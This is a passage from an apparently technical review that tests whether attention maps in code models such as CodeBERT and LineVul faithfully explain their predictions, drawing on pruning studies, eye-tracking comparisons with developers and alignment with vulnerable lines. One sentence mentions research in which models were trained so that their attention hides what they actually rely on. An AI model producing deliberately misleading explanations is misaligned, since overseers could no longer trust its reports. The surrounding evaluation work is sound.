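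They also examined failures on easy inputs. In translation, structural tokens got about 8 percentage points less attention in these cases than overall. They suggest amplifying the attention on important token types by hand, which would at least test whether the lower attention causes the failures, but they left that experiment for later.

### DietCode and SlimCode: pruning the input

Computing attention takes time that grows with the square of the input length, so shorter code makes for cheaper models. With DietCode, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, used attention to decide what to leave out:

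1. Run CodeBERT on a large collection of functions and average the attention that each word or symbol receives over all layers, heads and occurrences.
2. Compute an average for each of 21 kinds of statement, such as method signatures, loops and logging calls.
3. In a new function, keep the statements with the best scores that fit into slightly more than the desired length.
4. Delete the lowest-scoring tokens from the lowest-scoring statements until the code is short enough.

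They tested the method on code search using mean reciprocal rank, which is an average over searches where each search scores 1 if the right function comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. CodeBERT scored 0.74 on complete Java functions. With 40% of the tokens removed, it scored 0.71 when the tokens were selected by attention, 0.68 when they were selected at random, and 0.66 when the most common tokens were kept. The differences were smaller in Python, where the same three methods scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78, compared with 0.84 for complete functions.

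Attention-based deletion thus beat random deletion, but the comparison was unfair. The attention method mostly removes whole statements, while the random method removes tokens throughout the code. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately, deleting single tokens hurt performance much more than deleting statements. Some of attention's advantage may therefore come from keeping the remaining statements intact, and a test that deleted random statements would have shown how much.

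In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the importance of tokens without using attention. They first removed one type of token at a time and measured how far CodeBERT's scores fell in code search and summarisation. They scored the summaries with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written description.

| Removed | Share of tokens, search | Loss in search | Share of tokens, summarisation | Loss in summarisation |
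|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as brackets and operators | 51.4% | 2.8% | 52.3% | 0.6% |
| Method calls | 37.5% | 8.2% | 35.5% | 2.2% |
| Method signature | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Variables | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Control structures, such as `if` and `for` | 11.9% | 3.8% | 16.5% | 0.05% |
| Random tokens | 50% | 17.8% | 50% | 19.0% |

Per token, removing variables reduced code search performance about fifteen times as much as removing symbols. Wang and colleagues used these results to create a fixed ranking of tokens, with method signatures at the top and symbols near the bottom. Their tool, SlimCode, deletes the lowest-ranked tokens first. It beat DietCode at every level of pruning. The often-quoted margins, 9.46% in search and 5.15% in summarisation, are the largest for CodeBERT, measured with half of each function's tokens removed. The average margins over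 five levels of pruning were 6.48% and 4.27%.

The table and the attention results agree on method signatures. Signatures mattered most for summarisation in the table, and both DietCode's average attention weights and the decoder weights reported by Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues ranked signatures or method names first. The agreement does not extend to symbols. DietCode's heatmap of a Java function gives high weights to closing braces and semicolons, and DietCode suggests that CodeBERT treats them as necessary. In the decoder, the group of tokens that includes punctuation got only 6% to 8% of the attention. Whether an attention map highlights brackets seems to depend on which attention weights it shows.

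### What retraining hides

In both pruning experiments, the researchers pruned the training data as well as the test data, so the scores come from new models that had learned to work without the deleted tokens.

If the makers of the detector that relies on `log_info` in `greet` deleted every logging call from the training data and trained it again, the new detector couldn't learn the bad rule. It might learn to rely on `strcpy` instead and perform just as well, even though the first detector depended almost entirely on the logging call.

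A small loss after retraining therefore shows only that the remaining tokens contain enough information for the task. CodeBERT may have used brackets a great deal and then learned to do the task without them. A large loss is better evidence that the original model used the missing tokens. If it had not used variables, its score would have been attainable without them, and retraining should have come close to it. The 12.5% loss suggests that the original did use them, unless code full of gaps was harder to learn from for a model first trained on complete functions. Even then, the result concerns variables as a group across thousands of functions, so it can't show whether CodeBERT used `buf` in one of them.

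Wang and colleagues also objected to DietCode because attention reflects the model and its training data rather than the nature of the code. They compared the 1,000 tokens with the highest attention weights in CodeBERT and in CodeT5, another code model, and found a rank correlation of only 0.43. This is a good reason not to use one model's attention to prune code for another.

An explanation should reflect the model and its data, so the low correlation between different models' attention maps doesn't count against attention as an explanation. If CodeBERT relied on `log_info` and CodeT5 on `strcpy`, faithful maps of the two would have to differ. But the low correlation isn't evidence that the maps are faithful, since two wrong maps can also differ.

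Wang and colleagues also tested pruned code on GPT-4, which they could not retrain. They asked it whether 400 functions matched their descriptions, and half of the descriptions were wrong. Removing control structures lowered its precision from 0.85 to 0.65, a loss of 24%, compared with 3.8% for the retrained CodeBERT. The models and measures differ, so retraining may not fully explain the gap. GPT-4's scores were also erratic. Its score was 0.87 on code that SlimCode had cut to half its tokens, higher than on the complete code.

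### LeanCode: attention in context

The SlimCode paper argued that pruning should not depend on attention. *LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), four of whose five authors had worked on SlimCode, replies that the model's own attention weights are a better guide than human rules, and that DietCode used the wrong attention weights.

DietCode gives a token the same score wherever it appears, but the attention it receives in CodeBERT varies greatly with its location. Tokens tended to get high weights in method signatures, function calls and return statements, and low ones in conditions. LeanCode therefore stores a separate average for each token in each kind of statement. In summarisation, the average score was 5.91 in method signatures and 2.50 in `if` conditions. Using a single average per token removed most of this difference, giving 3.29 and 2.84.

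DietCode averages the attention between all pairs of tokens in a model not yet trained for search or summarisation. LeanCode uses only the attention weights closest to the output. For code search, these are the last-layer weights from the classification token to the other tokens. For summarisation, they are the decoder's weights over the input, and LeanCode scores each input token by its highest weight from any output word.

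The most important change for judging explanations was that Wang and colleagues trained the models on complete functions and pruned only the test inputs. The scores therefore show how well one fixed model performs without the deleted tokens. The table combines these results with those from the SlimCode paper. All are for CodeBERT in code search with half the tokens removed.

| Pruning method | Model retrained on pruned code | Model trained on complete code |
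|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| DietCode | 0.651 | 0.429 |
| SlimCode | 0.719 | 0.594 |
| LeanCode | not tested | 0.688 |

The two columns come from different experiments with different limits on input length, so small differences between them mean little. But DietCode's fall from 0.651 to 0.429 is large. Retraining probably explains much of why pruning had looked harmless.

LeanCode lost 5% of the original score, compared with 18% for SlimCode and 41% for DietCode. In summarisation with CodeBERT, the losses were 11%, 16% and 22% respectively. The high-attention tokens that LeanCode keeps are therefore nearly sufficient for a fixed model to perform the task, at least in code search. This is the best evidence so far that attention in a Transformer code model contains information about what the model uses. It is also consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that some heads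 are much more trustworthy than others.

It is still not a test of attention maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that score parts of an input, distinguishes two common tests of faithfulness. One keeps only the top-scoring parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while the other removes them and checks whether it changes. All three pruning methods resemble the first test. A map can pass that test by highlighting one sufficient set of tokens while leaving another uncoloured. For example, a detector might flag `greet` if it sees either `strcpy` or `log_info`. A map with only `strcpy` in red would pass, although deleting `strcpy` would not change the prediction.

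LeanCode also doesn't use the attention map of the function it is pruning. Instead, it looks up each token's average score in the training data for that kind of statement. Wang and colleagues considered using each input's own weights but rejected the idea because the model has almost finished the task by the time it has computed them, so pruning would save no time. The experiment therefore supports a general table of which tokens tend to matter in which kinds of statement, but it doesn't test the map of a single function, such as the one a developer would have for `greet`.

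Pruning the input of a fixed model also has a weakness, because the model's training data did not include functions with much of their code missing. The test therefore fails the validity condition from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A pruning method could score better simply because it leaves more natural-looking code.

Measured faithfulness can also depend on how the input is altered. *ICE* (2026) found this across languages when it tested attention and gradients on ordinary text. Gradients scored higher than attention for one model on French text (73.4% against 59.6%), but slightly lower for another model on German text (80.4% against 82.7%). The pruning studies provide no comparable result for code, since they compared different pruning rules but always removed tokens outright.

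Such tests may be less informative for more capable models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o functions with half the tokens missing and told it that the code was incomplete. Its precision in code search was 0.81 with LeanCode, 0.78 with DietCode and 0.76 with SlimCode, compared with 0.82 for complete code. With 400 examples, chance alone can move such a score by two points or more. GPT-4o could evidently do without many of the missing tokens or guess them, and if it guessed them, it may still have relied on them when they were present.

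Some evidence from individual programs suggests that attention maps do find these tokens. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rabin and colleagues shrank programs while keeping the model's output the same, and that the remaining tokens typically overlapped strongly with those that attention picked out.

### How strong must a weight be to count?

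Attention maps also have a stability problem, even when the code is unchanged. People who make the maps may hide all weights below some threshold to keep them readable. Research on code models has customarily used 0.3, and *What Do They Capture?* used this threshold when it concluded that CodeBERT's attention reflects syntax.

Anand and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of all attention values. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. In a function of 200 tokens, that is at most 1.5% of the row. In the invented matrix for `strcpy`, `buf` and `name`, all nine weights exceed 0.05, but only three exceed 0.3, and all three point to `buf`.

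Anand and colleagues treated each attention weight above a threshold as a link between two tokens and compared the links with the syntax trees of 3,000 Python functions. At a threshold of 0.3, most links in the best heads matched a real syntactic relation, which is why earlier results looked so good. But the links covered only a small part of the relations in the code. The heads with the most accurate links often did little more than connect each token to the next, and neighbouring tokens on a line are always syntactically related. A threshold of 0.05 best balanced accuracy and coverage for most heads.

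Anand and colleagues reversed one earlier conclusion when they used the lower threshold and chose heads for that balance rather than for accuracy alone. *What Do They Capture?* had found that the last two layers reflect syntax best, but Anand and colleagues found that the deeper layers reflect it less well in models built like CodeBERT. Someone who chose the last layer for a map because of the earlier result would have relied on a finding that depended on the threshold.

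They also found that attention captured only 30% to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of the relations that describe how values flow between variables. Links between keywords and variables were especially rare. In one example, `if` attended to `is` but not to the variable being tested. They inferred that the models can't properly follow the flow of a program, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of Transformers.

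Attention weights are not enough to support that inference. Information about the variable can reach `if` through `is` in a later layer, without any direct link. The larger models in the study also reflected syntax less in their attention, although they performed better on coding benchmarks. Anand and colleagues attribute this to memorised code and shortcuts, but it could equally mean that much of how larger models process syntax does not appear in the maps. Their experiment compared attention with the structure of code and did not test which tokens affected a prediction.

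### Renaming, reformatting and retraining

No published experiment seems to measure whether a code model's attention maps stay much the same when renaming identifiers, reformatting the code or retraining the model leaves the prediction unchanged. The available results concern related questions.

Several studies have tested whether the *outputs* of code models survive such edits. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports mixed results in its overview. Models generated code less reliably after changes to names, formatting or documentation, and similar edits disrupted their predictions of what a program would print or return. But models trained to fill in hidden tokens still did so after researchers renamed variables and reordered branches. These results can't settle whether attention maps are stable, because a faithful map should change when the output does.

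*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that score individual tokens often fluctuate under edits such as renaming. This claim covers such methods in general, not attention in particular. The paper's own alternative, which groups tokens by their internal vectors, has a reported instability of about 0.33 under renaming, on a scale where 0 means no change.

The closest evidence on how retraining changes attention maps comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained text models with different random seeds and found that the stability of the attention weights depended on the task. The correlation of 0.43 between CodeBERT and CodeT5 compares two different models, so it does not show how much CodeBERT's map would change if it were trained twice on the same vulnerability data.

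LineVul scores a line by adding up the scores of its tokens, so some instability follows from the arithmetic alone. If the `return` in `greet` moves from line 5 to the end of line 4, the merged line scores roughly the sum of the two and can rank above line 6, although the program behaves the same. Renaming `buf` to `destination_buffer` splits the name into more tokens on lines 3, 6 and 7, and each token adds its own score. Averaging the token scores would keep a line's score from growing with its length, but a name with many low-scoring tokens could then pull its line down.

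A proper test would rename variables or change the layout in functions that a detector flags, and keep only the versions for which the predicted probability barely changes. It would then match each line to its counterpart and compare how the attention map ranks the lines before and after the edit. To test the effect of retraining, it would train the same detector from several random starting points and compare the maps only where the detectors agree. Two detectors can give `greet` the same probability of 0.94 for different reasons, so the test would also have to delete the highlighted lines in each version to separate unstable maps from real changes in what the detector uses.

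## Do code models attend to what developers attend to?

To test an attention map by deleting code, researchers have to run the model again for every deletion. Many have instead compared maps with records of which parts of a program or a request programmers look at or consider important. Their results range from moderate agreement to none, partly because they measured attention in different ways.

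### Recording a developer's attention

The most natural method is eye tracking. A device below the screen follows the programmer's gaze and detects fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot for about a tenth of a second or longer. The device can't tell exactly which token someone is reading, so *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) counts each fixation toward four characters on either side and the lines directly above and below. In `greet`, looking at the middle of `buf` on line 6 would also raise the scores of `name` and of lines 5 and 7.

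A cheaper method needs only a web page that blurs all the code and reveals a few tokens at a time as the reader moves the mouse or cursor. Researchers use the time a token stays readable as the measure of how much attention it gets. Paltenghi and colleagues object that this makes people read unnaturally.

Researchers can also ask programmers to mark the important words. Marking records their considered opinion, whereas the time they spend looking at a word also depends on how much effort it takes to understand. An experienced C programmer may become suspicious after a glance at `strcpy`, then spend several seconds working out whether 64 is the right limit.

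Most comparisons below use Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ and is negative if the person and the model tend to rank tokens in opposite orders. In studies where people marked words, researchers compute an F1 score for the overlap between those words and the model's top five or ten tokens.

### Naming methods: regular and copy attention

In *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) used blurred code to collect 1,508 attention records from 91 people. The task was to name a Java method after reading its body, an extreme form of code summarisation. Two models did the same task: a convolutional network from 2016, which processes small groups of neighbouring tokens, and a Transformer from 2020.

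Both models had two kinds of attention. Regular attention mixes vectors, as in CodeBERT. Copy attention selects input tokens to repeat in the output. In the usual design, the model outputs the word $w$ with probability

$$P(w)=\lambda\sum_{t:\,x_t=w}c_t+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

where $c_t$ is the copy attention on the input token $x_t$, $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is the probability of choosing the word from a fixed vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the model gives to copying at that step.

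In a talk also titled *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Pradel (2023) gave the average correlations with human attention for all 250 methods and for the methods that the model named fairly accurately (an F1 score of at least 0.5 against the real name).

| Model and type of attention | All methods | Fairly accurate names |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
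| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention matched people's attention fairly well, but regular attention hardly matched it at all. The models gave little attention to text strings, which people found important, and much of the Transformer's regular attention went to syntax.

The copy result is weak evidence about ordinary attention maps, because a copy weight enters the output probability directly and is almost part of the prediction. Someone trying to name `greet` from its body would probably look at `name` and `log_info`, and a model that builds names by copying would copy from the same identifiers. A vulnerability detector like LineVul outputs a label and has no copy attention.

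Paltenghi and Pradel took the higher agreement for accurate names as a reason to build models that imitate human reasoning more closely. But methods that are easy to name could raise both agreement and accuracy without either causing the other. One method in the talk is named `updateState`, and its body mentions `state` on almost every line. People will look at that word, and a model that copies it will get at least half of the name right.

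*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) extended the comparison to program repair. According to Pradel's talk, developers fixed small Java bugs in 68 of 98 attempts, while only 2 of the 80 top-ranked patches from each model were plausible. With so few plausible patches, the experiment could hardly show whether human-like attention is associated with good repairs.

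### Exploring code: where does a developer look next?

Paltenghi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 25 developers over 92 sessions in an ordinary code editor. The developers answered questions about C++, C# and Python programs, such as what would happen without a certain function call. Three models with 6 to 16 billion parameters answered the same questions. The models' attention correlated weakly with the developers' gaze for CodeGen (0.22) and InCoder (0.20), both trained on code, and barely at all for GPT-J (0.04), trained mainly on ordinary text. Attention matched gaze more closely when both the developer and the model were right than when both were wrong, but the difference was statistically significant only for InCoder.

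They also tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares neighbouring layers of the model. Two tokens form a strong pair if the tokens that attend to the first in one layer also attend to the second in the next layer. Summing over all layers gives a score for every jump from one place in the code to another.

For CodeGen, these scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the developers' actual jumps, lower than the 0.56 between developers. The three highest-scoring lines overlapped by 47% with the three that a developer's gaze favoured, compared with 42.3% when the prediction came from another developer's session. The abstract makes the 47% sound more precise than it is by calling it an accuracy in predicting the next line.

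Early layers predicted developers' gaze better than later ones, and the very first layers did well on their own. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the tokens' initial vectors might almost be enough to predict gaze. If so, attention can resemble a developer's reading path before the model has done much of the computation behind its answer. That resemblance may be useful in an editor that suggests where to look next, but it is a bad sign for using attention to explain the answer.

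### Developers only partly agree with each other

A low correlation with human attention is hard to interpret unless we know how well people agree with each other. For comparison, Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a language model with about 350 million parameters to predict the share of total gaze time that programmers spend on each word. During training, a penalty pulls the attention in the model's last layer towards the recorded gaze. The table shows the Pearson correlations with human gaze.

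| Eye-tracking study | One person with the others | Trained model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within whole projects (10 programmers) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Describing single Java methods (10 programmers) | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Finding memory bugs in C programs (21 programmers) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The model sometimes beats individual people because it learns the average pattern, while each person has their own habits. It also has an advantage because its input includes both the code and a list of the words people fixated on, so it mainly has to predict how long they looked at each word.

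People agreed least when looking for memory bugs in C, the task closest to finding the flaw in `greet`. Su and McMillan suggest that the cause may be the short, uninformative names in C or the nature of bug hunting. Either way, one developer's gaze is a poor standard for judging an attention map for vulnerability detection.

Training on gaze shows that a model's attention can be made more human-like. Pruthi and colleagues similarly changed models' attention through training, but to hide what the models used. Gaze training isn't intended to deceive, but penalizing attention that doesn't look human still doesn't require the output to depend on the highlighted words.

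Human attention may nevertheless be useful for training. *EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking data to give more weight to certain kinds of token when training six small code models. Scores rose in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of training data. The reported scores come from the best runs that passed a quality check, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Better performance doesn't make the models' attention maps more faithful.

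### Removing tokens instead of reading weights

The disagreement might come from attention weights rather than from the models. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the weights by using SHAP, which estimates each token's influence by hiding different combinations of tokens and recording how the output changes. The paper compares these estimates for six models, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama, with the gaze of 27 programmers who summarised the same 68 Java methods.

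Whichever model and gaze measure were compared, the model's attention had a statistically significant correlation with people's gaze on at most 22% of the methods, compared with 85% between two models. Among the significant correlations, the average ranged from −0.33 to 0.01 between people and models, and from 0.55 to 0.76 between models. The models relied more than people on comments, return values and literals, and less on method calls. Closer agreement with people was not associated with better summaries.

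Li and colleagues noticed that the significant correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between, and inferred that the relationship varies greatly from method to method. But their significance filter explains much of the gap. In a method with few tokens, a correlation near zero can't be significant, so the filter removes it before averaging.

They offer three interpretations: SHAP may be the wrong tool, researchers may need access to the models' internals, or models and people may summarise code differently. The strong agreement between models fits the third, but it also fits a bias that SHAP introduces for every model, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

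### Twelve maps of one model

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of how much the choice of method matters. It studies code generation, so the maps colour words in an English request rather than in code. Two programmers first agreed on four kinds of important words: data types, operations, conditions and properties such as "largest". They then marked the important words in 1,138 Python tasks, on average 7 of about 30 words per task. A third programmer checked a subset.

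The six models were InCoder, PolyCoder, CodeGen, CodeParrot, GPT-J and GPT-4. All but GPT-4 had 1.3 to 6 billion parameters and were weak even by the standards of 2024. Kou and colleagues computed attention in twelve ways:

- **Six from attention weights.** They used the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and added up the weights either while the model read the request or while it wrote the code.
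- **Four from gradients.** They used plain gradients or gradients multiplied by the input vectors, again during reading or writing.
- **Two from perturbations.** One was SHAP. The other replaced each word with the one that BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, considered most likely in that position. They then had the code model write the program again and measured how much it changed.

The table shows the F1 overlap between the programmers' words and the model's top five tokens for seven of the twelve methods.

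| Method | CodeGen | CodeParrot | Average of the five smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, reading | 9.0% | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| Last layer, reading | 28.6% | 51.7% | 28.8% |
| Last layer, writing | 27.3% | 48.9% | 30.9% |
| All layers, writing | 25.4% | 44.3% | 33.2% |
| Gradient × input, writing | 39.5% | 50.6% | 38.3% |
| SHAP | 30.0% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Word substitution | 47.1% | 46.9% | 45.7% |

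For the same model and requests, the overlap ranges from 9% to 47%. Picking five words at random from an average task would give about 20%, so CodeGen's first layer does worse than chance, probably because many requests begin with "Write a function to" and the opening tokens of a text often act as attention sinks. Even the last layer of GPT-J gives only 7.8% during reading, but CodeParrot's last layer beats word substitution.

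Kou and colleagues recommend word substitution because it agrees best with programmers on average, but some of that agreement may come from BERT. In "sort the list", BERT can easily restore a missing "the", which leaves the request unchanged and gives "the" no score. It is less likely to guess "sort". Content words would therefore score higher than function words almost regardless of the code model. With this method, the five smaller models do have nearly identical overlaps with programmers, between 44% and 47%, although the overlaps based on their attention weights vary widely. GPT-4 is the exception, at 30%.

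Kou and colleagues conclude that the models don't reason about programming tasks like people. The overlap figures alone can't support this, because an inaccurate attention map would also differ from the programmers' attention even if the model did reason like a person. Overlap also doesn't track ability across the models. CodeParrot solved 3.6% of the tasks and had the highest overlap, while GPT-4 solved 67% and had the lowest overlap under word substitution.

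### Do the maps explain wrong programs?

Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs by hand, using the word-substitution maps, and judged that attention explained 57 of the errors (27%). For CodeGen it was 54 of 172, but for GPT-4 only 3 of 39. They sorted the errors into five patterns:

| Pattern | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model missed a condition | 6 |
| It missed a descriptive word, such as "individual" | 13 |
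| It missed an operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| It missed a data type | 7 |
| It attended to the right word but misinterpreted it | 25 |

One request was for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen wrote code that looks for "ab", so it rejects a lone "a". None of the highest-scored tokens were in the phrase "followed by zero or more", which fits the error. In another case, CodeGen had to compute the nth Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set into groups, but it wrote a factorial function even though "Bell" was among its highest-scored tokens.

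The Bell example belongs to the largest group of errors, in which the map highlighted the right word but the model still failed. Attention does not usefully explain these errors, because the same map would have looked reassuring beside a correct program. The other groups contain 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%.

Even those 32 need a comparison with correct programs. A list of five tokens can't cover seven important words, so some omissions are inevitable. If the maps of correct programs miss conditions just as often, the omissions don't explain the errors. A more direct test would be to reword the neglected phrase and check whether the error disappears.

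The drop from 31% of errors for CodeGen to 8% for GPT-4 suggests that the approach becomes less useful as models improve, although the GPT-4 sample is small, at 39 programs. Kou and colleagues speculate that very large models may interpret requests differently.

### Which maps do people prefer?

Kou and colleagues then showed 22 students eight requests with CodeGen's programs and three highlighted versions of each request. The students didn't know which method had produced which version. They rated how well the highlights matched their own attention on a scale from 1 to 7. SHAP scored 5.13, gradients 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. The students also thought SHAP explained the model's success or failure best, and most wanted to see it in real use.

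It is unclear which attention weights the students saw. Kou and colleagues describe them in the study design as the last layer's weights while the model writes code, but in the results as the sum over all layers. The difference matters because the top ten tokens overlapped with the marked words by 45.2% for the last layer, which is above SHAP's 41.1%, but by 39.3% for all layers, which is below it.

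Of the methods shown, gradients had the highest overlap with the words that the two programmers had marked, at 49.2%, yet the students felt that SHAP matched their attention better. The eight requests may have been unusual, or the students may have judged the highlights by something other than those words. Either way, overlap with marked words does not reliably predict even how plausible people find a map.

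After seeing all the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to know which part of the request led to which part of the code, or to see reference code. Their caution was reasonable, since CodeGen solved fewer than one in four of the benchmark tasks.

### Newer models and real bug reports

*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more capable models and 319 real bugs. Given the faulty function and its bug report, Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 65% of the bugs, gpt-oss-20b 52% and Qwen3-32B 41%. The paper defines "attention" as the effect that removing part of the report has on the model's repair, so its results concern what influences the models and don't test attention weights.

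In all three models, the bug description had more influence in successful repairs and software version information had more influence in failed ones, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b. Four developers also marked the most important sections and phrases in 100 reports. For Qwen3-32B, the only model in this part of the study, closer agreement with the developers' markings was associated with more successful repairs.

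In the summaries Li and colleagues studied, by contrast, agreement and quality were unrelated. The two studies used different tasks and different human data, since Li and colleagues tracked gaze while Ehsani and colleagues asked for considered judgements. The link between agreement and success is still only a correlation. A clear bug description gives developers and models the same obvious passage to rely on, and it also makes the bug easier to fix.

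### From agreement to explanation

A map of `greet` that highlights line 6 would agree perfectly with developers who look mostly at that line, even though the detector relies on the logging call. Agreement with people is evidence only of plausibility. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, avoids calling such agreement "accuracy" because an explanation can contain human reasoning that the model never used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Developers would at least have a reason to doubt a map that looked strange.

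Disagreement is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes:

- **A poor map.** The model relies on `strcpy`, but the map highlights a semicolon because it shows the wrong layer.
- **A poor model.** The map correctly highlights `log_info`, and the model has learned a bad rule.
- **A different but sound method.** The model compares the buffer size of 32 with the limit of 64, while a hurried developer looks only at `strcpy`. The map highlights two numbers that the developer overlooked.
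- **A poor record of people.** The developers looked at different lines, or looked longest at what was hardest to read.

Experiments on the model can separate the first three. If changing the highlighted tokens hardly affects the output while changing other tokens does, the map is wrong. If the highlighted tokens matter, researchers can then test the model on code where the suspected rule gives the wrong answer, such as a safe function with a logging call. A detector that flags this function because of `log_info` has learned a bad rule. A detector whose answer changes correctly with the buffer size and the limit has probably learned something useful, whether or not developers look at the same tokens.

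Comparing models with developers makes more sense after such tests, because a mismatch is then evidence about the model rather than a possible sign that someone drew the attention map from the wrong layer.

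## Can attention highlights mislead a developer?

A developer looking for the flaw in a flagged function will probably read the highlighted lines first. This works if the detector relied on the flaw and the map correctly shows what the detector relied on. Either condition can fail without the other. Several studies of vulnerability detectors have found highlights that mostly miss the flaw, but they often don't establish which condition failed, and they provide even less evidence about what developers do with such highlights.

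### A wrong map and a bad rule

Suppose a good detector flags `greet` because the limit of 64 on line 4 exceeds the buffer size of 32. But its attention map highlights line 7, a harmless logging call, perhaps only because that line has many tokens. The developer reads line 7, finds nothing wrong, and may dismiss a correct warning. The map is wrong in this case, and a better map of the same detector would solve the problem.

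Now suppose the detector relies on the logging call, and the map faithfully highlights line 7. The developer sees the same highlight, but a better map would not help, because the detector did not use the flaw to make its prediction.

A bad rule like this also makes the detector useless for checking a repair. Deleting the logging call makes the warning disappear while the overflow remains. Changing 64 to 31 removes the overflow, but the warning stays.

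The two failures can also make each other harder to notice. If the detector relies on `log_info` but the map highlights `strcpy`, the developer finds the flaw and concludes that the detector has learned to recognize buffer overflows. This causes harm later, when the detector misses another function with the same overflow but no logging call.

### Measuring the overlap with the flaw

Pintore and colleagues proposed a measure called Detection Alignment (DA) for how well highlights match the flaw. An explanation method gives each line $l$ a score $r_l$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The label $g_l$ is 1 if the dataset marks the line as vulnerable and 0 otherwise. Then

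$$DA=\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l,g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l,g_l)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the vulnerable lines' scores. The denominator is the number of vulnerable lines plus the sum of all other lines' scores. A map gets a perfect 1 only if every vulnerable line scores 1 and every other line scores 0. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses count as 0.

They trained three Transformer detectors (a small version of CodeT5, LineVul, and a detector based on CodeBERT) on three collections of C and C++ functions (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul). They tested them all on BigVul, which marks individual lines. Besides attention, they used two methods that trace the output back to the input. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer.

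| Training data | Detector | F1 score | DA, first-layer attention | DA, last-layer attention | DA, AttnLRP | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
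| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on BigVul classified functions very well (F1 0.91), but its alignment was only 0.12 out of 1. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without the flaw drive most of the correct warnings. LineVul trained on PrimeVul performed too poorly to include.

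### How bad is a score of 0.12?

The function with the `strcpy` flaw on line 14 and the highlighted `memcpy` on line 18 shows how the measure works. Line 14 had a score of 0.354, and the scores of all other lines added up to 7.392, so the alignment was

$$\frac{0.354}{1+7.392}=0.042$$

If line 14 had been the brightest line in the function, with all other scores unchanged, the alignment would still have been 1/8.392, or 0.12. The measure penalises maps that spread some colour over many lines, even when they rank the flaw first. A developer who reads the lines in order of their scores cares about the ranking, so an average of 0.12 is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. It is compatible with the report that LineVul placed a flawed line among the top ten for 65% of the functions it detected as flawed.

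The detectors trained on Devign give a stronger reason for concern, because they are nearly useless on BigVul, yet their highlights overlap with the flawed lines as much as LineVul's do. Their F1 scores there are 0.10 to 0.13, compared with 0.91 for LineVul and about 0.11 for flagging every function in the test set. The functions LineVul missed can't explain the similar overlap, because an F1 of 0.91 requires catching at least 83% of the vulnerable functions. What LineVul learned from BigVul apparently did not move its highlights towards the flawed lines.

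AttnLRP and integrated gradients produced no better highlights than attention maps overall, and worse ones for LineVul trained on BigVul. Both methods should have done clearly better if the attention maps were the only problem, which suggests that the detectors also learned bad rules. This isn't proof, because the same penalty for spread-out scores applies to every method, and Pintore and colleagues did not delete lines to find out which ones the detectors used.

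The highlighted `memcpy` is also inconclusive, because Pintore and colleagues report how common the call is in vulnerable training functions but not in clean ones. Even so, the example shows how a highlight could misdirect a developer. Checking the bounds of a `memcpy` is sensible in C, and a developer who found nothing wrong with line 18 might stop looking.

Several details of the experiment make the exact figures uncertain:

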